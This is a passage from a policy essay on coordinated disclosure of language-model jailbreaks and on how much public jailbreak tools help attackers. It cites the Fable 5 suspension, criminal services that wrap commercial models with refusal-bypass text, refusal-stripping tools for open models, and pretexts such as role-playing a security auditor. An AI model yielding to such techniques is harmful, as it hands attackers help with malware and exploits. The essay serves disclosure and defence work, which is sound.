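Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work "at a high level" once the embargo ends, after a repair or a reasonable wait, but confidentiality agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Under that rule, a host could publish an account of the jailbreak but could never load the prompt into a public page. This is stricter than ordinary software practice, where researchers often publish working exploit code after a patch. The stricter rule is probably right if the prompt still works on some of the models the page can reach. If every provider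 has blocked the prompt, hosting it does little harm but is also of little use to visitors.

If a provider doesn't answer, the host should try another route before concluding that it doesn't care. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that they needed personal contacts, which most people don't have, to get findings to the right team. CERT/CC is a reasonable next step. According to the survey by Longpre and colleagues, its form accepts reports about any company's system and is one of only three that let reporters stay anonymous, which matters to those who use a pseudonym. If the provider still doesn't respond, the host is justified in telling the public that the provider has an unrepaired weakness and hasn't replied. That doesn't extend to publishing the prompt, because the people a jailbroken model might harm aren't responsible for the provider's silence.

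A host's duties also start again whenever it adds a model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme, tried its known jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the day of its release, and 11 worked. It counted 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. These are the vendor's own figures, and the Fable 5 count is probably low because the model was suspended before the test finished. A host that adds a model on release day with its old prompts loaded may therefore be publishing several new attacks at once. The host could first run the old prompts privately, report any that work, and offer the new model without them until the embargo ends. Visitors would lose little, since they could still ask the new model ordinary questions.

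Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. A day is little time to spend on releasing a universal jailbreak responsibly, but it is enough to put off a volunteer who doubts that anyone will reply.

### The channels that existed in August 2026

In an account published on 3 August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that most of those routes had conditions.

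| Company | Route for a jailbreak report | Terms or response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty programme that researchers must be accepted into | Confidentiality agreement covering prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
| Anthropic, for the same weapons | Bounty programme that researchers must be accepted into | No disclosure outside the programme without consent, even after repair |
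| Anthropic, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Programme open to anyone | Unpaid; no confidentiality agreement; publication once the timing is coordinated; free to tell other affected companies |
| Google | Feedback button and legal complaint form | No acknowledgement from the button; no promise of action from the form |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | An automated reply to the one report they describe |
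| Meta | None identified | Jailbreaks outside the scope of any disclosure programme |

The confidentiality agreements are the most serious obstacle to coordinated disclosure because they have no end date, so a researcher who signs one may be unable to publish even after the company has fixed the flaw. It is also unclear whether the agreements allow a participant to warn a second company whose models have the same weakness, so a host with a prompt that works on both Claude and GPT could lose the right to tell one company by joining the other's programme. The survey by Longpre and colleagues looks more encouraging, since 9 of the 12 systems it covered allowed public disclosure, but those 12 included incident databases and forms for conventional security flaws as well as routes for reporting jailbreaks.

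Companies have good reason to want some secrecy, because criminals may use a jailbreak to do serious harm if a researcher publishes it before the company fixes the flaw. A company that pays for a finding will want a guarantee that this won't happen. Anthropic has also argued that a lack of legitimate, well-paid reporting channels is dangerous, since a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market. These are good reasons to pay finders and to embargo their findings until the flaw is fixed, but they don't explain why a finder should stay silent afterward.

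The developers also grade the severity of reports, mostly by unpublished criteria. A finding that one company puts in its top category may be of little interest to another. Each has a motive to grade low, because admitting to a universal jailbreak undermines its claim to have withstood outside testing. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has good contacts at the laboratories and still reports that they dispute severity, set their own timetables for repair and don't guarantee to act. His complaint deserves some weight because FAR.AI works for these companies and has little to gain by annoying them.

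Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google has a point, since blocking one prompt doesn't fix the underlying weakness. But a slow repair is a reason for a longer embargo, and it hardly explains why a company would not want the report. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools, they could complain about a particular answer but had nowhere to describe the method that produced it.

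The worst case they describe involves xAI. Its bounty programme excludes "model issues" and directs people to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. Someone may have read his email, and the company may have quietly fixed the flaw, but a person who reports a flaw and hears nothing back can't tell whether it was fixed or ignored.

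Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that written records of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence", which gives a company a reason not to acknowledge reports. The motive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence, which could also result from having too few staff to answer reports.

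These terms can change within weeks. Anthropic's open programme was only about a month old when it was described, so a host should read the current rules before sending anything. In August 2026, a host had a good channel for reporting a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5, but no channel nearly as good for reporting a universal jailbreak that worked on a dozen companies' models.

### When notice seems pointless

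Researchers sometimes skip the private report because the technique is already public. ADVERSA, a paper on jailbreaking, notified no provider for that reason. An embargo can't keep a public technique secret, but the provider may not know that the technique works on its current model. 0DIN's 11 successes on Fable 5 all came from known jailbreaks. Combining public techniques can also produce new jailbreaks. Research by one of the two AI Frontiers authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that anyone could look up.

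A host who uses a public technique should still tell the providers but needn't always wait for them before publishing. If the exact prompt has circulated for months and the host has only confirmed that it still works, an email on the day of publication is enough. If the host has combined old methods into something more reliable, or shown that they defeat a new model, the finding is new and should have an embargo.

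Open models raise a different problem, because an embargo cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz reports a complaint from security professionals that attackers can run open models with the guardrails removed while defenders face restrictions on the best commercial ones.

Notice can still help people who use the model through a company's servers, where the company can add a classifier. It also lets the developer test the next version against the prompt before releasing it. A short embargo would be enough for both. Before treating the prompt as an open-model problem, the host should check whether it also works on commercial models. If a prompt written for Llama also works on Claude or Gemini, the longer embargo should apply.

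The hardest case is a weakness that nobody can fully repair. Some jailbreaks use requests that honest users also make, so blocking those requests also blocks legitimate uses. Disclosure rules don't fit these jailbreaks, because the rules assume that a flaw can be removed without affecting the product's useful functions. In June 2026 the US government, Amazon and Anthropic disagreed about a jailbreak of this kind, and hundreds of millions of people temporarily lost access to a model.

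### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the public and had much stricter classifiers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive programme. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and the government did not object.

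Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and it presented the result as a threat to national security. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and supplied no details of the threat.

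The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to the company statement that Willison quoted the next day. It was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a specific company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on access to AI models unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. It couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, and access to Fable was gone by about 10 p.m.

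David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's case the following day, as Tom's Hardware reports in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separated the consumer product from a cyberweapon. He also said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Sacks, the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, which he called inconsistent for a company that presented itself as safety-first and had lobbied for regulating Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be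 minor.

In the letter, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a broader reason. He wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the Fable jailbreak.

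In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow. It said that Amazon's method led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak would have given an attacker almost no extra help, because models already on sale could do the same tasks.

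Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The best outside support comes from Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who thought it absurd to call this a dangerous jailbreak. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says that Anthropic had shown her the research paper privately and that she seemed to be the only outside expert to have read it. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because finding a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and she describes the experiment in enough detail for Amazon to correct any errors.

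The government was right to take the report seriously. Officials who hear that a consumer product may give access to a cyberweapon can't know within an afternoon that the bypass exposes only a small part of its abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to repair the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated. Anthropic may well have been too sure of itself. But officials could have learned most of what they needed to know from a quick comparison with older models, and Anthropic says it explained during that day's talks that other models could do the same. An administration official said that other models were not a threat because they fell below the standard Mythos had set. That reasoning makes sense when applied to the model's full abilities, but the jailbreak had not given access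 to them.

The process also had few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted roughly this outcome, in which Anthropic could block the technique only by making the model less useful to people who had a good reason to ask.

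The government restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Lutnick based the decision on the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to the notice quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that he said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did think that of the old safeguards, the suspension is even harder to justify, though this is only Anthropic's account of their opinion.

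The dates can help in deciding how long an embargo should last. Under extreme pressure, Anthropic made a narrow repair in less than three weeks. A provider that asks for six months to block one prompt should have to explain why, although a small company without Anthropic's staff might have a good reason.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that a central body notify the affected laboratories and the relevant government agencies at the same time. This would protect the public if a provider ignored a serious report. But in the June episode, officials who had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak took a model away from everyone over a result that weaker models could match. Until governments and companies agree on a measure of severity, which Anthropic and several partners have begun to draft, someone who finds a jailbreak should normally tell the provider first. Going straight to the government makes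 sense when the danger is immediate or the provider has refused to act.

Researchers who report a jailbreak privately no longer have full control over who learns of it. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks, so it may pass on what they report. Some researchers will welcome that, but others, especially those outside the United States or working under a pseudonym, may decide not to report what they find.

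### A jailbreak kept private

In July 2026 Pliny, who usually publishes quickly, withheld a technique that he claimed was a universal jailbreak. Whatever his reasons, this was more cautious than adding it to G0DM0D3, where anyone with an OpenRouter key could have used it.

Coordinated disclosure requires telling the provider about a jailbreak as well as withholding it from the public. A provider that doesn't receive the technique can't repair the flaw, and someone less scrupulous may find the same thing. The claim also remains unconfirmed, because the public can't judge it. Such claims need checking. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher said in June that he had jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined his examples and answered that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, while the rest contained only general information already available elsewhere. Neither Anthropic's judgment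 of its own product nor a screenshot from someone whose reputation depends on breaking models settles the matter.

Both sides would benefit from a competent third party that could run the prompt, report whether it worked and keep it private until the provider fixed the flaw. BT6's open-data rule excludes bounty programmes with permanent confidentiality agreements, but not necessarily an embargo with an end date.

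### FLARE-AI and the proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose such a third party, which they call a clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, check submitters' identities and grade each jailbreak by a common standard. Outside specialists would judge whether answers on subjects such as pathogens were accurate. The clearinghouse would then tell every affected laboratory at once, set a limited embargo and help the laboratories share fixes. Afterwards the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the laboratories. The clearinghouse would also publish how often jailbreaks occurred, how severe they were and how long each laboratory took to fix them.

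In the meantime they ask the companies for narrower confidentiality agreements, published grading criteria with a right of appeal, and permanent programmes instead of contests that last a month or two. They also want the companies to make more use of an existing agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of this requires new technology, and the companies could adopt most of it within weeks, so presumably they don't want to.

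FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues released on 1 July 2026, would do part of the clearinghouse's work. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and two of the paper's authors work at CERT. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual material depicting children. If the last answer is yes, the tool refers the reporter to the authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise the reporter provides six pieces of information, with up to 30 fields available for more detail, and the tool suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report. It then produces a file in a standard format that different organisations' software can read. The reporter can download the file and send it personally,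 or choose recipients and let the tool deliver it.

For a host whose prompt works on twenty models, using FLARE-AI is much better than filling in twenty forms. It is less clear how well delivery worked at launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that FLARE-AI sends submissions directly into CERT/CC's process. But Zhu and colleagues, who built it, called it a demo in their announcement and said that only a few organisations, which they did not name, were receiving reports. For other organisations, the tool produced a list of recipients and a file to download. The builders are more likely to be right about their own system, so a host who used it in July could not assume that CERT/CC or any particular provider had received the report, and would have been wise to send the file directly as well.

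Even with every connection working, FLARE-AI could not set an embargo, judge whether a jailbreak was serious or make a provider reply. Its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also chose not to store reports centrally, partly because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for attackers. A clearinghouse that graded jailbreaks and held them under embargo would have to keep such a collection. It would need very good security, and it should probably delete or publish the details of each flaw soon after the repair so that it has fewer old prompts to protect.

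Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July 2026, may not be the right place to report jailbreaks. Moussouris describes it as covering open-source software and critical infrastructure, and jailbreaks of commercial models don't obviously fall within either. After the Fable 5 order, many researchers would also hesitate to give a working jailbreak to the government that issued it. They have more reason to trust CERT/CC, which has spent decades coordinating repairs among competing companies, but it can't require any of them to accept a jailbreak report.

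## Whether public tools help attackers

A criminal can use a tool without gaining anything he lacked before, so a tool should be judged by its counterfactual uplift, meaning how much it adds to what he could do without it. If a fraudster gets an email from godmod3.ai that he could also have got with a prompt from Telegram, the uplift is perhaps ten minutes of his time.

How much a public jailbreak page helps attackers depends heavily on what it is compared with. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. That is a sensible way to measure what AI adds to crime, but it would overstate what a jailbreak page adds, because someone without the page can still find another jailbreak, download an open model or ask a commercial model for something it doesn't refuse.

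How much a public jailbreak page helps attackers depends on whether it gives answers to people who couldn't have got them before, whether it saves time for those who could, and whether the answers help any of them cause harm. If the answers are useless for causing harm, it hardly matters how many people get them or how fast.

### Trim's scanner

The fullest account of a criminal building on jailbreaks in 2026 is Maor (2026), in *Cato CTRL Insights*, which describes a Russian-speaking hacker who calls himself Trim. Trim joined a Russian-language crime forum on 13 March and posted a guide to getting malware out of Claude Opus. On 21 June he returned with a product, AI Pentest Checker, which scans a website for weaknesses and produces a report in under ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 handles the most serious findings, and an open model, GLM-5, explains how to exploit them.

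Maor, who heads threat intelligence at the security company Cato Networks, mentions no public jailbreak page. Trim presented the methods as ones his income depended on, and by Maor's dates, he posted them on 13 March, twelve days before G0DM0D3 appeared. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, dates the post to 31 March, six days after G0DM0D3, but he is summarising Maor's research and may have swapped the digits. Trim did use public software elsewhere in the product, combining the AI models with fourteen scanning tools, including Nuclei, which legitimate testers also use.

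The guide also listed what to do if Claude kept refusing. Readers could switch to one of several other models, or rent a server for $3 an hour and run a copy of GLM-5 with its refusals removed. For readers who wanted Claude but had no account, Trim recommended a reseller who charged $4 for an API key. Readers could use these options even if every jailbreak in the guide stopped working, so the jailbreaks probably helped them less than the headlines suggest.

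Cato sells protection against people like Trim, and some of Maor's language is stronger than his evidence. Maor calls the product commercially deployed, but Trim was offering free keys to the first fifty testers and looking for partners who could make money from it. Maor reports no victims or paying customers. The claims that one of Trim's methods works 90% of the time and that his prompt derives from leaked instructions for Fable 5 come from Trim himself.

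Maor considers the leak of Fable 5's instructions enormously important because he thinks they are the main thing stopping the model from helping criminals. This seems wrong, because the model's refusal training and Anthropic's classifiers would still work if everybody could read the instructions.

### Kriminal.ai

Kriminal.ai is a chatbot that its operators sell openly to criminals for $12.99 to $99 a month, with a limited free version. The security vendor ThreatDown analyzed its website and reported in *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* that Kriminal has no model of its own. The site's code lists xAI's Grok as the main model and OpenRouter as the route to Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. The site adds a block of text to each request to get past the models' refusals.

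ThreatDown doesn't trace that text to a public source. The part it printed is so generic that the operators could have written it themselves or copied it from almost anywhere.

SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats Kriminal's use of Grok as confirmed because the code names Grok and the chatbot gave the same answer when researchers asked. The code also lists Claude but doesn't show how Kriminal obtained access, so SecureWorld rightly treats that as much weaker evidence. The two findings on Grok agree only about the company, since the code lists versions of Grok 3 while the chatbot called itself Grok 4. The code is the better evidence, because chatbots are often wrong about what they are and the code links to the page where the operators top up their xAI credit.

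Kriminal advertises more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. ThreatDown couldn't check these figures, and a seller has an incentive to inflate them. Even if they are accurate, they average about eight messages per user, which looks more like curiosity than regular use by criminals.

Like G0DM0D3, Kriminal puts a web page in front of other companies' models and adds the jailbreak for the user. The two differ mainly in whose account is billed for the answers. A G0DM0D3 visitor uses a key from an OpenRouter account, which OpenRouter can close. Kriminal's customers pay in cryptocurrency without proving who they are, and xAI presumably sees only the operators' account.

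G0DM0D3 was already free and easy to find when Kriminal set up its current web certificate in May 2026. Some of Kriminal's customers may not have heard of G0DM0D3. The others are probably paying for anonymity and convenience, which suggests that a free page where visitors use their own accounts is a poor substitute for what criminals want. A host who supplied the account as well as the prompt would probably be offering something much closer to Kriminal's service.

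Jailbroken models had been resold before. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*, Cato had traced two other tools on hacking forums to commercial models from xAI and Mistral.

### Prompts on the forums, and time saved

Criminals also trade the prompts themselves. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) collects examples from June 2026. One forum member wrote that Telegram channels and bots were selling jailbreak prompts cheaply. Another user claimed to have working jailbreaks for nearly every major model. A third posted a complete, free jailbreak file for Fable 5, with explanations, the day after Anthropic released the model.

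ZeroFox, which sells threat intelligence, warns that it can't always verify what it relays, and it doesn't report testing any of these prompts. Some probably don't work. But if even a few do, people on those forums would gain little from a public tool. Outsiders would gain more, because they would otherwise have to find the right channel and trust an anonymous seller with their money.

The time that a public jailbreak page saves an attacker is easy to confuse with the time that the jailbroken model saves. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian speaker who spent years running a Telegram channel aimed at Trump supporters, with about 17,000 subscribers. In September 2025 he began using a jailbroken Gemini to write posts, set up servers and model victims' passwords. He already had the audience, so much of what he gained was labour, but he also turned to automated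 fraud and credential theft at the same time and may not have managed those alone.

Gemini did all of that work. A public jailbreak could have saved him only the time he spent getting past the refusals, which might have been an afternoon. If a user would have found another jailbreak the same day, the page's uplift is just that saved time, but if the user would have given up, it is all the help the model gave afterwards.

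Criminals seem to use AI mostly for routine work. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that they mainly use it to speed up everyday tasks such as drafting phishing messages. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development.

Security companies disagree about how many criminals use AI. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, which is undated, finds that only a limited number build generative AI into their toolkits. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in September 2026 that it was safe to assume they all used it in some capacity, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Both could be right, because a criminal can ask a chatbot to improve an email without building one into an attack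 tool. Neither statement shows how many of these criminals needed a jailbreak.

Many attackers don't need a jailbreak. *Researchers Provide Breakdown of Generative AI Misuse* (Campus Technology, 2024) summarises a study of about 200 incidents of AI misuse reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The most common tactics involved imitating people, and most cases relied on easily available features that took little technical skill. The study predates AI agents that can hack, and it doesn't cover unreported misuse. Still, a public jailbreak can't be much help to someone whose request the model would have granted anyway.

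### Public prompts in Google's threat reports

Google can see what people type into Gemini, so its reports are the most direct evidence of what known hacking groups do with public jailbreaks. According to Computer Weekly, Google described only a "handful" of cases in January 2025 in which attackers made low-effort attempts with publicly known prompts. One advanced hacking group copied prompts from the internet into Gemini. The attempts failed, TechTarget reported, and Google saw no original or persistent efforts to improve on them.

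The public prompts didn't help attackers at all in those cases, but this doesn't show that they never do. Google was mostly describing groups it already tracked, which are among the people least likely to need a ready-made web tool. The unskilled attackers whom such a tool helps most would rarely attract a threat-intelligence team's attention. Google also has a commercial interest in showing that Gemini's safeguards work. Finally, a prompt that fails repeatedly is easier to notice than one that succeeds on an unknown account or one that an attacker saves for later.

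Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that attackers were relying on simple pretences. For example, a group that Google tracks as UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and used that pretence to look for flaws in routers. Someone who can invent such a cover story doesn't need a library of prompts. Google also said that in early 2026 attackers had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" against the core security of the leading models. That is hard to reconcile with Trim's claims, unless a breakthrough means much more than getting some forbidden answers.

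Google found attackers using public software to get access to the models. One China-linked group tried a script from GitHub that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them to avoid paying. Another used published programs to pool accounts with several AI companies, which spreads the cost and makes any one ban less disruptive.

Attackers seem to have more trouble getting access to models than getting past refusals. In a September report, Google's analysts called the cost of premium models and computing power "one of the primary barriers" to criminal use of AI, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). A page that requires visitors to pay for their own commercial models does not lower that cost.

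Some criminals steal access to AI models. Google found a server that was managing more than 23,800 stolen credentials, including keys for AI services. In the worst cases that Google's incident responders handled in 2026, intruders ran up about $1 million in charges on victims' accounts, according to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026). A page that accepts an OpenRouter key can't detect whether the visitor stole it, so a free jailbreak page could be quite useful to a thief with spare keys.

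### Published attack tools in real intrusions

Published hacking software is a better-documented comparison, because investigators can often recognise the program an intruder used. In 2026 Google caught attackers using or testing several open-source frameworks in which AI agents search for weaknesses, write attack code and adjust to the results. The table includes these frameworks and the access tools from the May report.

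| Published software | What it does | Where Google saw it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike and Strix | AI agents that find weaknesses and check them | A suspected China-linked group, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| CAIRN | AI agents that assess a target and choose the next step | Intrusions at organisations that included US aerospace companies | Rediff |
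| PentAGI, in a customised version | Reconnaissance and scanning for flaws | Organisations across Asia, from late August to early October | Rediff |
| Phalanx | Automated exploitation | A China-linked espionage group's experiments | Help Net Security |
| Claude-Relay-Service and CLI-Proxy-API | Pooling of AI accounts | A China-linked group that has targeted governments in South and South-East Asia | Google Threat Intelligence Group |

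Capable groups clearly use what others publish, as Bejtlich argued before the dispute extended to language models, but they don't necessarily depend on it. Google also found China-linked groups trying to build their own automated frameworks, so they might have managed without the public ones after some delay. Publication mainly saves such groups time and money.

Counts of this kind probably exaggerate the share of attacks that involve public tools. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, current frameworks favour speed over stealth and leave recognisable traces. Investigators will therefore tend to catch someone who runs PentAGI more often than someone who runs an unfamiliar private program.

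The number of attacks has risen. Google found that disclosures of software flaws and exploitation of them both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. According to Google figures also reported by NTN24, attackers exploited an average of 8 zero-days (flaws exploited before a fix exists) a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August 2026 alone.

The figures don't show that published tools caused the increase, and one exceptional month isn't enough to establish a trend. Disclosures rose along with exploitation, so attackers may have had more flaws to choose from. AI models were also getting better at finding flaws, whether or not anyone published a framework around them.

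Studies of the effects of publishing exploit code for a particular flaw have another problem. Researchers tend to write exploits for the flaws that matter most, and attackers prefer those flaws for the same reason. If flaws with public exploits are attacked more often, the code may have caused some of the attacks, but attackers might have chosen the same flaws anyway. Timing can help slightly in judging the code's effect. Attackers were using the public code for React2Shell within hours, so it almost certainly made them faster, but nobody knows whether they would otherwise have needed two days or two months.

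That delay may be shrinking. In September 2026 Google had not yet seen attackers run a fully autonomous attack pipeline. By November it had found exploit_agent, a system on an exposed server that compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Investigators also found victims' stolen data on the server. An attacker with a system like this can start from the patch, though published exploit code would still save some work. NTN24 lists such code among the sources these systems draw on.

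Published code can also become less useful when there is too much of it. After PHP's developers patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, most of them probably written by language models. Defenders had to check them while looking for real attacks, and attackers presumably had to sort through them too. A page with a jailbreak that reliably works might save people more time when there is more to sort through.

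Rediff reports that exploit_agent used models its operator hosted locally, while NTN24 mentions both local models and leading commercial ones. The operator may not have needed a jailbreak for the local models.

### Open models without their refusals

Heretic, a free program on GitHub, removes the refusals from open models. In May 2026 the Financial Times used it to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes and without specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's report, carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

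Weidmann also told the newspaper that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. There could be far fewer users than downloads, since one enthusiast can easily account for dozens. Many users presumably want fiction with some violence in it, or an assistant that doesn't lecture them, rather than help with a crime. But even if the true figures were a tenth of what Weidmann claims, anyone who wanted an altered model could still find one.

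This greatly weakens the case against a jailbreak tool aimed at open models. An altered copy of Llama, once downloaded, no longer refuses in the usual way. It needs no account, costs nothing per message and leaves no record with any provider. A page that jailbreaks the ordinary Llama saves the user only a download and some setup. It is more useful to someone whose computer is too weak to run a large model, but even that person can rent a server, as Trim told his readers.

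The same argument is much weaker for the strongest commercial models. Heretic can't alter Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, because outsiders don't have their weights. If a public page gives attackers a jailbreak prompt that works on one of these models, they gain abilities they can't get from a model they download.

Open models have historically narrowed the gap with the leading commercial ones within six to twelve months, according to the Financial Times. Suppose only the newest commercial model can do a certain task at release, and an open model can do it nine months later. A jailbreak published on release day gives attackers nine months of help with that task that they couldn't get from an open model, while one published eight months later gives them one month.

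The gap also depends on the task. For years there has been no meaningful gap in writing fraudulent emails. Even in cybersecurity, where the newest models are far ahead, Anthropic found that weaker models could match what Amazon's jailbreak had obtained from Fable 5. A host can estimate what a jailbreak adds by trying the same requests on an altered open model and seeing how much worse the answers are.

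Altered open models may be much worse than jailbroken commercial ones on some subjects. OpenAI, for example, removed dangerous material from the data it used to train its open GPT-OSS models. Software like Heretic can remove a model's refusals, but it can't supply knowledge the model never acquired. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, doubts that such filtering makes a model safe and thinks it could leave the model with too little knowledge to recognise malicious requests. If filtering does work in a field like biology, a jailbroken commercial model with fuller knowledge could give real uplift there, however many altered open models are available.

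### How good the answers are

Jailbreakers usually count an attempt as a success if the model answers, but the answer may be wrong. Researchers have trouble checking whether it is correct, because judging instructions for a weapon takes an expert, and testing them would be dangerous and illegal.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. The questions included 1,000 multiple-choice items on biosecurity, 1,000 school-level mathematics word problems and a set of competition problems. The researchers instructed or trained versions of Llama 3.1 to treat these subjects as forbidden. Given a simple instruction to refuse, the version with 70 billion parameters refused more than 99% of the word problems.

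The researchers used a different method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They reworded math word problems so that one about apples, for example, became one about bombs, and the model's own safeguards made it refuse about 93% of them. Strange wording could also make a model worse at arithmetic, so the researchers wrote another version of each problem with unicorns and magic potions instead of bombs, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that version.

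The "jailbreak tax" is the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses once a jailbreak has worked:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

*The Jailbreak Tax* measures accuracy after a jailbreak only on the questions the model answered, so a jailbreak doesn't get a higher tax just because the model often refuses.

The researchers tried eight methods, all of which got past the refusals on mathematics. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%, so a model that had solved 95 problems in 100 would then solve about 8. The methods that substantially changed the request caused the largest losses, while some others caused almost none. Methods that got past the refusals about equally often could still differ enormously in the quality of the answers they produced.

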